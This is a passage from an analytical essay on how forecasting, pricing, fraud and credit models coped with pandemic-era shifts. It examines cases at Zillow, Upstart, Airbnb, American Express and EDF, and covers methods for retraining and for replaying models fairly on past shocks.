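where x stands for the facts about a booking. If τ(x) isn't zero, customers with the same recorded facts have become more or less likely to buy. They found such changes, but the method needs outcomes from the new conditions. They trained it on bookings that included March to August 2020 and tested it on September, so an airline that followed the same procedure would have waited half a year for the answer.

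The causal forests may also raise false alarms. In a simulation, Garg and colleagues changed the rate at which customers arrived, and the method classed about 23% of them as more likely to buy than before. They count this as a success, but the classification was wrong if the simulated customers' buying habits stayed the same, as the description suggests.

As possible fixes, the paper suggests retraining with more weight on the shifted bookings, using a separate model for each new pattern, or setting prices by rules based on expert knowledge. It documents and diagnoses the failure but doesn't test any of these fixes.

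### Recommendations, search and fraud alarms

Reports from the spring of 2020 sometimes described a deliberate change as a malfunction. Amazon normally gives prominence to sellers that use its warehouses, but that spring it appeared to favour sellers that shipped their own goods. Heaven's source for this was Rael Cline, whose consultancy advises Amazon sellers. Cline, judging from outside the company, thought Amazon had adjusted its algorithms to relieve its warehouses. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* then included the change in a summary of systems that new shopping habits had "flummoxed", although the recommender was working as Amazon intended if Cline was right.

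The original article also reported less disruption at the fraud-detection firm Featurespace than the summary suggests. Its founder, David Excell, told Heaven that the pandemic had not hit the firm's models too badly. People were still using Amazon and Netflix as before, and they were making fewer of the large purchases and visits to new places that look suspicious. Engineers had to intervene only for purchases of items such as garden equipment and power tools.

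Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) reports that American Express had planned to finish releasing a new fraud model by March 2020. The model uses more than 1,000 decision trees to estimate the chance that a purchase is fraudulent, and the company declines the card if that chance is too high. When the pandemic began, customers started to spend large sums at once, visit unfamiliar supermarkets and buy online what they used to buy in person, all of which can look like fraud. New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022) reports that tests before the release showed the new model would have raised far too many alarms.

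American Express held back its new fraud model and rebuilt it. In the meantime, staff manually overrode the existing model for the types of purchase it was likely to flag wrongly. The rebuilding was slow partly because other organizations had also moved online, and the team struggled to get enough computing capacity from Amazon's cloud service. A stage of testing that usually takes weeks lasted from about March to September. The company released the model to 10% of cardholders in November 2020 and to all 112 million cards in January 2021, which limited the damage the model could do if it was still wrong. The fraud team noticed no major problems, but the company published no false-alarm rates for either model.

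Most accounts of recommendation systems contain no measurements. Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes chosen by human stylists with the help of algorithms, saw sales of leggings and similar clothing rise 350% in one quarter. Pressman (2020) wrote in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that stylists had to get better at anticipating customers' tastes because the algorithms were "out of the loop". Heaven also mentions a large streaming company with recommendation problems, but doesn't name it or say what went wrong.

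Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, measured recommendation quality using click records from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. They trained a neural network separately on one week before the pandemic and one week in each of three waves of infection, then checked how often the next article a reader clicked was among the model's ten recommendations. This hit rate rose from 27.7% before the pandemic to 37.4% in the first wave, and stayed near 38% in the later waves.

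The hit rate improved, probably because readers were clicking on fewer articles, most of them about the virus, which made them easier to predict. The recommendations also became less varied, which the hit rate does not reflect. A measure of topic overlap among recommended articles was about 14 times as high in the first wave as before.

Kolb and colleagues tested each model on data from the same week as its training data, so they don't show how an outdated recommender would have performed. They could have tested that by running the November 2019 model on clicks from March 2020.

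*Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) reports a live test at another food-delivery company, comparing models by how often customers went on to buy. Weekly retraining raised this rate by 2.5% over a model that was never retrained, and daily retraining raised it by 20.3%. Egg mentions the pandemic as a possible cause of drift but gives no dates for the test. The gap between weekly and daily retraining suggests that what customers wanted, or which restaurants were available, kept changing from day to day. A model retrained weekly would have caught up with a single lasting change after a week or two.

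Of the four main uses of models considered here (lending, trading, demand forecasting and recommendation), recommendation is therefore the least documented. Platforms have the records needed to measure what happened, but outsiders can't tell from a list of popular searches whether the results got worse.

### Treating pandemic behaviour as permanent

Retraining on pandemic data can cause the opposite error. At DoorDash, Cai found that models trained on pandemic orders often overpredicted demand because they extrapolated from months of growth. A shop that stocked up based on such a forecast would have had excess inventory when the growth stopped.

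Some American retailers had too much stock in 2022. In June, Target announced that it would cut prices and cancel orders to clear its surplus. Target didn't say in the announcement whether a model or its managers had overestimated demand, so the announcement isn't evidence of a model failure.

According to *How we knew COVID was over*, a 2026 post by Airbnb data scientist Katz, guests changed when they cancelled their bookings during the worst of the pandemic, and one of the company's forecasting models adapted to this. The model still reflected the pandemic pattern after guests returned to their old habits. Routine retraining updated its numbers but left the outdated assumption in place. The team found the problem only after the forecasts had missed in the same direction for a long time, and then had to change the model's structure. Katz recommends treating errors that keep falling on one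 side as a sign that new data alone won't fix a model.

Another change at Airbnb did last. Guests began to book closer to their travel dates, and this affects income because

trips in a future month = bookings made now × share of those bookings that are for that month

Suppose Airbnb takes 1,000 bookings, and the share for trips more than three months away falls from 30% to 20%. Total bookings look normal, but the forecast has lost a third of its distant trips. Katz reports in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that Airbnb's total bookings had largely recovered by late 2021, but that at the end of 2022 the gap between booking and travel was still shorter than before the pandemic. Cancellations did return to normal, so a team would have been wrong to assume either that everything would recover or that nothing would.

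Katz's team built a model that estimates the direction, size and speed of such a shift. They tested it on forecasts for July 2020 to March 2021. Ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained only about 54% under the old model and close to 80% under the new one. The new model cut forecast error by 31% according to the post's text and 24% according to its table. The test began in July because the model needed several months of data after the shock, so the method would not have helped in March 2020.

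To get forecasts sooner, Airbnb looked at places where the same change had already happened. Booking lead times, for example, fell in Europe in February 2020 and in North America four to six weeks later. Katz's *When history fails you, borrow from geography* describes using reopened markets to set the initial forecasts for similar markets that were still closed, then giving local data more weight as it arrived. At first, staff chose the comparable markets by hand. The method depends on a shock reaching some places before others. Katz's *How we knew COVID was over* reports that, on held-out data from the recovery, the method cut forecast error by slightly more than half compared with refitting the old model, to within a couple of points of its pre-pandemic level.

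## Zillow and Upstart: pricing homes and loans through stimulus, inflation and rate rises

Zillow, which bought homes to resell, and Upstart, whose model prices personal loans for banks and investors, faced the consequences of each forecast for months or years, whereas a delivery company can correct a bad demand forecast within days, after some late meals. Zillow and Upstart are both listed companies, so their losses are on record, but most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from executives who were defending the business.

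### Why Zillow had to forecast house prices

Zillow runs a popular American property website. Through a service called Zillow Offers it also made cash offers to homeowners, repaired the homes it bought and put them back on the market, a business known as iBuying. Owners usually got a little less than they might have got elsewhere, but they didn't have to show the house to dozens of strangers. Zillow's profit on each home was

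resale price − purchase price − repairs − selling and financing costs

Zillow set a home's purchase price at the start but learned its resale price only after repairing and selling it. The company therefore had to predict how prices would move over the following months, as well as accurately estimate the home's current value.

Suppose a hypothetical company pays $400,000 for a house, spends $20,000 on repairs, interest and selling, and sells it four months later. If prices rise by 1.5% a month, it sells the house for about $424,500 and makes a profit of $4,500. If they rise by 0.5% a month, it sells the house for about $408,100 and loses $11,900, although the house has gained value. The company could protect itself by assuming slow growth and offering $16,000 less, but in a booming market most owners would then sell to someone else.

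In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*. On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) announced a write-down of about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it would buy in the fourth quarter. It decided to close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

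The service took in $1.17 billion from those 3,032 sales, or about $387,000 per home. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, or 8% of the average sale price. This probably overstates the average forecasting error, because under accounting rules a company must record the losses it expects on unsold homes but not the gains. But a much smaller error would still have wiped out a thin margin.

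### What went wrong at Zillow

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, telling investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman, a property news site. US house prices were still rising that autumn, but more slowly than in the spring. A model that projected the spring's pace forward would have led to losses like those in the example even without a fall in prices.

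Sellers' choices made such errors more expensive. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at MIT, told NPR that owners know about hidden faults and the local market, and that people who sell to an iBuyer tend to have homes that are hard to sell. Suppose a model values two houses at $400,000 because their records look the same, but one has a damp basement and is worth $380,000, while the other is worth $420,000. If the company offers $400,000 for each, only the owner of the worse house accepts, and the company loses $20,000. If the model's errors double, so does the loss, even though the model is right on average in both cases.

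Barton said that 90% of the sellers Zillow negotiated with ended up doing something else, so there was ample opportunity for this kind of selection. But sellers had known more than Zillow since the service began, so their knowledge can't by itself explain why the big loss came in the summer of 2021. It may have combined with the slowdown in price growth. When growth slows and a model still predicts the earlier rate, the company's offers look generous to nearly every owner, and it buys the most homes when its forecasts are worst.

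Shortages of labour and materials also delayed repairs. Zillow's home-selling division had revenue of $1.2 billion, below its forecast of $1.45 billion, partly because some sales slipped into the next quarter. Delays add interest costs and force the company to forecast further ahead. These delays can't account for most of the write-down, though, because Zillow attributed it to the prices it had paid for homes that quarter.

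Barton's explanation leaves out what managers did. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had been trying to catch up with its larger rival Opendoor, in an effort called Project Ketchup inside the company, and had made its offers more generous to buy more homes. If so, Zillow lost part of the $304 million because it was trying to grow quickly, and would have lost that part even with a good model. Measuring it would require the model's forecast, the final offer and the resale price for each home, which Zillow hasn't published.

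Opendoor provides a rough comparison. It bought about 15,200 homes in the same quarter, well over 50% more than Zillow, without a write-down anywhere near as large. The analyst Mike DelPrete said at the time that it looked "impressive in comparison". Opendoor's results are some evidence that homes could be priced sensibly in the summer of 2021. But the company kept buying into 2022, when mortgage rates more than doubled and prices fell in many cities. For the third quarter of 2022 it reported a net loss of $928 million, including a $573 million write-down of its homes.

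Zillow seems to have made avoidable mistakes in 2021, and Barton seems to have been right that the business was riskier than Zillow could accept. He said iBuying made sense only on a much larger scale, which would have needed too much of the company's capital. If Zillow had stayed in the business with a better model, it would have owned thousands more homes when prices began to fall.

### Upstart's loans after the stimulus

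Upstart's model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the loan's interest rate depends on that estimate. Banks and credit unions keep most of the safer loans, institutional investors buy most of the riskier ones, and Upstart earns fees. When defaults exceed the forecast, the lenders and investors bear most of the loss at first.

Stimulus payments made these forecasts wrong in both directions. Girouard (2022), Upstart's chief executive, wrote in *Update on Upstart’s Credit Performance and Funding Model* that the payments led to a large fall in default rates in 2020, and that their end in late 2021 led to a large rise. He expected 12 of the quarterly batches of loans sold to institutional investors to beat their target returns and five to fall short. (That makes 17 batches, but the period he gave, 2018 to 2021, has only 16 quarters.) He expected every batch held by banks to meet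 or beat its target.

The five weak batches were presumably among the most recent. Someone who borrowed in mid-2021 had built a good repayment record with government help and then had to repay most of the loan without it. Girouard called the rise in defaults "expected", but if the model had predicted it, the interest rates should have covered it. He also wrote that a risk model can't reliably predict major policy changes. Upstart aimed to react faster than other lenders and to reach its target returns on average over an economic cycle.

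He argued that the loans had done well by that standard. An investor who had put the same amount into every quarterly batch could expect a return of 9.8% a year before costs, against a target of about 8%. But few investors would have done that, because Upstart's lending grew fast in 2021 and the later batches were much larger. For example, if four batches of $100 million each returned 10% and a fifth of $400 million returned 4%, the average return per batch would be 8.8%, above the target, but the average return per dollar would be only 7%.

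Girouard also defended the model by saying it had "never been more accurate", meaning at ranking borrowers by risk. He published default rates for almost two million loans, arranged by credit score and by Upstart's own risk grade. Among borrowers with similar credit scores, default rates rose steadily from the best grade to the worst, while within each grade they varied little by credit score.

This supports the claim that the model ranked borrowers well, but it exaggerates the model's advantage over the credit score. Upstart's table covers only people who got loans. The model would have approved someone with a poor score only if other facts were reassuring, such as a steady job, so the poor scorers in the table were safer than most people with such scores. A good ranking also didn't help investors, because the model was poorly calibrated. It predicted too few defaults, so the interest rates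 were too low for the defaults that followed.

Upstart's lenders responded by lending less. In August 2022 Upstart told shareholders to expect a 25% drop in revenue from one quarter to the next. Its lending fell 14% over the year, and early in 2023 it cut 365 jobs, about 20% of its staff. Upstart (2023) compared the end of stimulus to "a simulated recession" for its borrowers. It also blamed the Federal Reserve's rapid rate rises, which had made lenders cautious. Both explanations are plausible. A bank might have cut back in 2022 even if its Upstart loans were performing as promised, so the fall in lending is a poor measure of how wrong the model had been.

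### How the Upstart Macro Index works

In 2022 Upstart changed its model to respond faster to the economy, and early in 2023 it began publishing the Upstart Macro Index every month. The index estimates how much economic conditions, such as inflation and unemployment, are raising or lowering losses on Upstart's loans. To calculate it, Upstart has to separate the effect of a worse economy from the effect of riskier borrowers, since both lead to more defaults.

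Upstart does this with what it calls a loan-month model, which estimates the chance of a loss and of early repayment for every month of every loan. In simplified form,

index = losses this month / losses expected this month from the same loans in a normal economy

Suppose Upstart has 10,000 safer loans, of which 0.2% would normally default in a given month, and 5,000 riskier loans, of which 0.6% would. It expects 20 defaults from the first group and 30 from the second. If 65 borrowers default, the index is 65/50, or 1.3. If Upstart then doubles the number of riskier loans, it expects 80 defaults, and 104 defaults would again give an index of 1.3. A riskier mix of borrowers leads to more defaults but doesn't raise the index, because expected defaults rise too.

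The model can then apply the index to new applicants. Someone with a 6% chance of default in a normal economy has a 7.8% chance when the index is 1.3. Multiplying every forecast by the same number corrects the calibration without changing the ranking of applicants, but only if the economy has changed every borrower's risk by the same proportion. In late 2025 the index was about 1.2 or 1.3 for borrowers with weak credit scores and "quite a bit higher" for those with scores in the low to mid 700s, according to Upstart's finance chief, Sanjay Datta. A single multiplier would have overstated the first group's risk and understated the second's.

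The method also depends on the loan-month model estimating borrowers' risk correctly. If Upstart starts lending to a new kind of customer and underestimates their risk, the extra defaults will look like the effect of a weaker economy. An analyst can check for this by comparing defaults on older and newer loans in the same month. A weak economy should raise defaults on both, while a mistake about new customers should affect only the newer loans.

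The index reduces label delay because Upstart can treat a missed repayment as an early sign of trouble instead of waiting years for the loan to run its course. About 105,000 repayments fell due each day in late 2025. However, the index measures the current month's conditions, and a new loan will be exposed to conditions over several years.

### The tightening of summer 2025

Upstart released a new version of its model, Model 22, in May 2025. Its conversion rate, the share of applications that end in a loan, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second, and in August the company raised its revenue forecast for the year. Then the index rose by almost 0.2 points over the summer. A rise of that size from 1.4, for example, would increase every loss forecast by about 14%.

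The model approved fewer people, set higher interest rates and offered smaller loans. The refusals were concentrated among the riskiest applicants, while the safest still got offers at slightly higher rates. In the third quarter, more people applied than in any quarter for over three years, but the conversion rate fell to 20.6%. Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans worth about $2.9 billion. Analysts had expected $3.3 billion, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025).

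The lower conversion rate is enough to explain that gap. Dividing the number of loans by the conversion rate gives about 2.08 million applications. At the second quarter's rate, these would have produced about 497,000 loans, worth $3.3 billion at the average size of $6,670. But the model may not have caused the whole drop in the rate. Paul Gu, then Upstart's technology chief, acknowledged that the company's marketing had reached people somewhat less likely to get a loan, which would have lowered the rate even if the model hadn't changed.

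Part of the tightening was also a reasonable response to borrowers having started to repay early. Early repayment is usually a sign of healthier finances, but a loan that ends early earns less interest to offset losses on bad loans, so the model raised its rates.

Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) contains differing accounts of the episode. Girouard called it a "speed bump" and said that the system was behaving as designed, though the model had perhaps overreacted. He said that "having a model that overreacts is better than having ones that underreact", because the model had since become less conservative. When an analyst asked whether the model had given a false warning, Girouard wouldn't call it that, but a few minutes later Gu said that in hindsight one could.

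Upstart's results give Girouard's argument some support. Third-quarter fees were about 6%, or roughly $16 million, below the company's plan, and it lowered its forecast of annual fees from $990 million to $946 million. After the first episode, by contrast, many of its lenders paused or cut back during 2022, and Upstart laid off a fifth of its staff in early 2023. Being too cautious for one summer cost Upstart much less than not being cautious enough in 2021. Applicants might see it differently, since an overreaction also denies loans to people who would have repaid them. The comparison would also change if overreactions happened several times a year.

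John Hecht, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. David Scharf of Citizens Bank wondered whether Upstart's model was really different from those of other lenders that use machine learning. On the call, Reggie Smith of JPMorgan pointed out that two competitors, LendingClub and SoFi, had just had strong quarters and asked whether Upstart was losing customers to them. Girouard replied that he didn't know how quickly other companies' models responded to the economy, and that a lender can always find a way to grow. The rivals' growth suggests that they either didn't see the signals Upstart saw or gave them less weight. It doesn't show that Upstart was wrong, because the rivals might have been underpricing risk.

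Gu traced part of the swing to sampling error. Upstart has millions of repayment records, but only some come from any one month, and its customers are a small sample of the population, so the index moves a little by chance even when the economy is steady. He said new techniques had cut this error by about half, and that Upstart expected them to halve the unwanted monthly swings in conversion caused by calibration.

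Better measurement and smoothing the index over several months both make a model steadier by removing noise. Smoothing, like a longer training window, also slows the model's response to real changes, while better measurement does not. Gu described his team's work as better measurement, but Girouard said he expected a model that was "a little less responsive", which sounds more like smoothing.

He also told the analysts that "we don't overrule the model". The company accepted the model's individual decisions during the summer, but then in one sense overruled it by changing how it responds to the economy. That is probably a better way to intervene than reversing decisions one at a time, because staff can test a new rule on past data before they use it.

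### The shareholder suits and the results of 2026

Investors have sued Upstart over both episodes. The first suits, filed in 2022, accused the company of hiding that its model could not account for economic factors such as interest rates. A judge dismissed some claims in 2023 and let others proceed, and in March 2025 the court allowed shareholders to sue as a group. The case was still going on when the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse last reviewed it in June 2025.

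Anthony Dunn, a shareholder, filed the second suit in California on 7 April 2026, making nearly the opposite complaint. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic news, and that executives overstated its accuracy and misled investors about the revenue it would bring in. Upstart's shares fell 9.7% the day after it reported its third-quarter 2025 results. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, described the case as surprising because lenders usually get into trouble for lending too freely.

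These are allegations, and one of them rests on an ambiguous quotation. Dunn's lawyers write that executives admitted they had "knowingly" made the model more conservative. Gu's words were "we were knowingly making a choice with our model", which could mean that staff made the model more cautious or that they accepted its caution. If staff set the level of caution, the episode would be little evidence about automatic adaptation. The complaint also describes the overreaction as a flaw in how Model 22 separates good borrowers from bad ones. Gu said on the call that this separation was the best Upstart had ever measured, and attributed the swing to calibration. If he was right, an older version with the same calibration method might have tightened similarly.

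The suit was at an early stage in mid-2026. Berger Montague, a law firm seeking shareholders as clients, listed it as pending, with a deadline of 8 June for investors to apply to be lead plaintiff.

Upstart's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $365 million, 42% more than a year earlier, and its lending was up 50%, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). In the third quarter revenue was $370.5 million and lending reached $4.12 billion, about 44% more than in the quarter when the model had tightened. The 2025 episode therefore did no lasting damage to lending, but these figures don't establish whether the model is well calibrated, because the borrowers of 2026 still have most of their repayments to make.

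### One company, two opposite errors

Upstart's model adjusted too little for the end of the stimulus, and four years later it adjusted too much to a brief rise in risk. The company's response to the first error probably contributed to the second. Upstart had invested heavily since 2022 in making the model react quickly, and Gu said that being "a little overly responsive" was a side effect of that work.

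It doesn't follow that a speed somewhere in between would have avoided both mistakes. As with the choice of a training window, the right response depends on how long the change will last, and for a lender it also depends on the length of the loan. Suppose the index is 0.2 points above its usual level and a fraction ρ of any excess survives from each month to the next. Over a loan of n months, the index will then be above its usual level by an average of

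0.2 × (1 − ρⁿ) / (n(1 − ρ))

For a three-year loan, this is about 0.01 if half of the excess remains after each month and about 0.14 if 98% remains. If the usual level is 1.4, the lender should raise its forecast of losses by less than 1% in the first case and by about 10% in the second. The index is the same in both cases at first, so the lender faces the reversal problem again, and it also can't reprice a loan it has already made.

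The evidence is also stronger for the first error than for the second. The first was visible in repayments on loans that Upstart itself expected to miss their targets. The second is inferred from the index easing soon afterwards and from executives conceding that the model may have overreacted. Nobody can observe whether the people it refused that summer would have repaid, but Upstart does have repayment records for those it approved at higher interest rates in July and August 2025. If these borrowers have defaulted much less often than the model predicted, it was too pessimistic, but if they have defaulted about as often as predicted, the tightening was justified.

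Upstart faced another test in autumn 2026, when inflation rose to 3.7% and its daily lending in October was 9% lower than in September (Ehsan, 2026, *Upstart's CEO Keeps Buying the Stock, and Now Its Co-Founder Is Too*). The company cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion (StockStory, 2026, *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars*). Gu, who had replaced Girouard as chief executive in May, blamed the economy. The drop in lending could mean that the model had tightened again, or that investors wanted higher returns before they would fund loans. If the model did tighten, Upstart will find out only from later repayments whether its steadier model reacted by the right amount.

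## Retraining methods replayed on past shocks

Upstart has changed how quickly its model reacts to the economy, but nobody can observe how a slower or faster version would have done in 2021 or 2025. A replay can compare several versions by running each one through the same historical data in time order, as if it had been in use then, and recording its errors. Replays take little effort, but they easily let a method use information that nobody had at the time.

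### What makes a replay fair

On each replayed date, the method should use only what was available then. That excludes the outcomes of recent cases, because of label delay, and any later corrections to the data. Statistical offices revise figures such as economic output, so the replay needs the versions published at the time. Agyekum and Obese followed this rule when they tested inflation forecasts.

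The researcher should also choose settings, such as the length of the training window, using data from before the shock. If someone tries ten windows on data from 2020 and reports the one with the lowest error, a firm in March 2020 should have expected a larger error, because it could not have known which window would do best.

Few published replays meet every condition. Violating a condition does the least harm when it helps all the methods equally, because they can still be compared fairly.

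### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

Electricity demand suits this kind of test because the outcome is known within a day. EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate effects, such as a smooth curve for temperature and another for the time of year. EDF's model also uses demand from the day before and the week before. Its forecasts are usually off by about 1%, but in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdown they were off by about 5%, and experts had to correct them.

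Obst and colleagues, who worked at EDF, trained a GAM on data from 2012 to August 2019 and replayed several ways of updating it. The best single method was a Kalman filter, which corrects a model a little after each new observation. It leaves the curves alone and gives each part of the model a multiplier that can change over time. With only one multiplier, θ, the model would be

demand = θ × f + noise

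where f is the old model's forecast and θ starts at 1. Each day the filter makes a forecast, compares it with actual demand and moves θ part of the way towards the value that would have been right:

new θ = old θ + g × (actual − forecast) / f

g = f²P / (f²P + σ²)

Here P measures the uncertainty in the filter's estimate of θ, and σ² is the variance of the daily noise. After each step, the filter reduces P to (1 − g)P, because the new observation has improved the estimate, and then adds a small amount, Q, because θ may have drifted since.

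Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model forecasts 60 gigawatts, actual demand is 51, and the noise is typically 1.2. With P at 0.0001, as it might be in ordinary times, g is 0.2, θ falls to 0.97, and the next forecast is about 58, which is still far too high. If an analyst raises P to 0.01 on the first day of the lockdown, g is 0.96 and the next forecast is about 51. With Q at zero, g then falls to about a half on the second day and a third on the third. In effect, the filter averages the data since the lockdown began and almost ignores earlier data.

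The table gives the average percentage error of the main methods.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Recent demand only | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Kalman filter, no break date | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, with break date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
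| Mixture of methods | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Mixture including a "Saturday" model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter improved forecasts slightly even before the lockdown, so EDF would not have lost accuracy by having it in place beforehand. The accuracy of the method that used only recent demand changed less than the fixed GAM's when the lockdown came, but its forecasts were poor throughout because it ignored the weather.

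In the first month, the filter without a break date reduced the GAM's error by 1.2 percentage points, and entering the date by hand reduced it by another 0.9. Entering the date required only a little hindsight, because the government announced the lockdown and EDF could have entered the date at the time if it had already built the option. A lender could not do the same for a gradual change in borrowers' behaviour, which has no such date.

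Italy had locked down a week before France, so for the Italian adjustment, Obst and colleagues measured how the Italian model's weights had changed and applied the same changes to the French model. Airbnb similarly used forecasts from markets that had reopened. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with a break date and 3,005 for the fixed GAM. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the second month the adjusted model's error was about twice that of the fixed GAM.

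A mixture removes the need to choose one method in advance. It averages the forecasts and shifts weight towards the methods that have recently improved the average. An inaccurate method can still be useful if its errors are in the opposite direction to the others'. If one forecast is 4 units too high and another is 6 too low, an average that gives them weights of 60% and 40% is exactly right. The "Saturday" model forecast every day as if it were a Saturday, and its own error was 6.1% in the first month. It predicted too little demand while the other methods predicted too much, so adding it reduced the mixture's error.

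That last improvement depends on hindsight, because Obst and colleagues added the Saturday model after seeing that lockdown days looked like Saturdays. Without that model, the mixture did slightly worse than the best single method in the first month and slightly better in the second. They also used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which makes every method look more accurate than it would have been in real use but probably doesn't favour any one of them much.

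A live competition removed most of these advantages. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes how the organisers released data one day at a time for an undisclosed place with roughly a million people. From 18 January to 16 February 2021, entrants had to forecast each hour's electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead. They also had to rely on real weather forecasts, which in 2020 had missed the temperature by an average of 3.0°C. De Vilmarest and Goude reduced this to 1.7°C by correcting for recent errors. Their winning entry applied Kalman filters to several models and mixed the results. For a neural network, the filter updated only the last layer. According to *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021), two of the top three teams used online mixtures.

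The competition is better evidence than the French replay because nobody knew the outcomes, but it began ten months after demand had changed. It therefore tested how well the methods followed unsettled demand and provides little evidence about the first weeks of a shock. De Vilmarest and Goude also adjusted their method by trial and error during the competition, and their published results are for a version they improved afterwards. That version estimates how fast the multipliers are changing, so users don't have to enter a break date.

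### Economic data in credit models

A lender waits years to learn whether borrowers will repay, so it can't correct its model daily. But it can feed the model current economic figures, so that forecasts change before any borrower defaults. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested two ways of doing this on mortgages from Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders. The models were trained on loans made in 2004 and 2005 and tested on loans made from 2007 to 2009. Each model used a loan's first twelve months to predict whether the borrower would fall 90 days behind in the following two years. Borrowers fell that far behind on 1.3% of the 2004 loans and 9.8% of the 2007 loans.

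The economic figures were the national unemployment rate and the change in house prices over a year. The simple way is to add them as extra inputs to a model made of decision trees. The other is to let them control how the model reads a borrower's payment record. In simplified form, Tan's model keeps a running score for each borrower:

score this month = a(z) × score last month + c(z) × new trouble

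where z stands for the economic figures, a(z) sets how long old trouble keeps counting, and c(z) sets how much new trouble counts. Suppose a missed payment is worth 1 point. In a good economy, with a at 0.8 and c at 1, it still counts for 0.51 points three months later. In a bad one, with a at 0.9 and c at 2, it counts for 1.46. The economy can change the size of the penalty, but more trouble can never lower the score, a property that bank supervisors expect.

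Tan measured ranking with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much adding the economic figures changed the AUC of a model that started at about 0.86 on the crisis loans.

| | Crisis loans | Test loans from the same years as the training loans |
|---|---|---|
| As plain inputs | −0.002 | +0.017 |
| Built into the structure | +0.015 to +0.021 | +0.013 to +0.014 |

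A gain of 0.02 means that the model correctly ranks two more out of every 100 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter. Plain inputs did slightly better when the training and test loans came from the same years, so a lender that tested only on such data would have chosen them.

The tree models failed in the crisis because trees can't extrapolate, the same problem seen in inflation forecasts. Unemployment was between 4.4% and 5.6% in the training data but reached 10% in the test data. The functions a(z) and c(z) are smooth, so they kept responding to changes beyond the training range. Such extrapolation is still risky. When Tan replaced the economic figures with the calendar date, using the same structure, the AUC on crisis loans fell by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another.

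The gain came mainly from comparing loans made in different years. A borrower with a 2007 loan was much more likely to default than one with an identical record and a 2009 loan, and a model that includes economic figures can score the two differently. Tan found no reliable evidence that using state-level figures improved the ranking of loans made in the same year. The method would therefore help a lender that keeps one cut-off through good and bad years, but probably not one that only wants to pick the best hundred of today's applicants. In Tan's test, when a single cut-off approved 80% of the crisis loans, the default rate among approved loans was 1.60% without the economic figures and 1.39% to 1.50% with them. At a 90% approval rate, the improvement was no longer consistent.

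Recalibration could in principle do the same by rescaling each year's scores to match that year's defaults, but the lender would have to wait two years for those defaults, after it had already made the loans. An index based on missed payments, like Upstart's, shortens the wait but still needs some borrowers to fall behind first. Unemployment and house-price figures come out within a couple of months.

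The headline result, though, relies on some labels that a lender wouldn't have had in time. A loan made in December 2005 reached its first anniversary in December 2006, and its outcome over the next two years was complete only in December 2008. A lender scoring the 2007 loans on their first anniversaries, during 2008, didn't yet have all those outcomes. Tan also trained a version only on 2004 loans, whose outcomes were all known by the end of 2007. There was still a gain, but in two runs it was only 0.004 and 0.009. Tan attributes the drop to the small range of economic conditions among those loans, which is plausible, but a real lender would have faced the same limit.

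The results above average five tree models trained with different random seeds. When Tan used single models, the ranking of crisis loans got worse in three of ten runs. On loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company, the gain in the same crisis was 0.006 to 0.013. On loans made in 2020 and 2021, it was 0.004 to 0.005 for Fannie Mae and indistinguishable from zero for Freddie Mac. Unemployment had soared in 2020, but relief programmes protected borrowers from much of the damage, so treating unemployment as a sign of default helped less.

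### Whether to learn from a crisis year

Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, replayed yearly retraining on about 539,000 Freddie Mac mortgages. For every year from 2008 to 2022, they trained five models on all earlier years and forecast which loans would default in the next twelve months. The models' AUC stayed high in the financial crisis, dropped considerably in 2020, when defaults were unusual, and then recovered.

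Kündig and Sigrist also forecast the total loss on the loans, including a tail loss that should be exceeded in only one year out of a hundred. After training on 2020 data, every model predicted a very high tail loss for 2021, but defaults then returned to normal. Relief policy probably caused part of the 2020 spike in defaults, because Kündig and Sigrist count any loan 90 days behind as a default and many borrowers had permission to skip payments.

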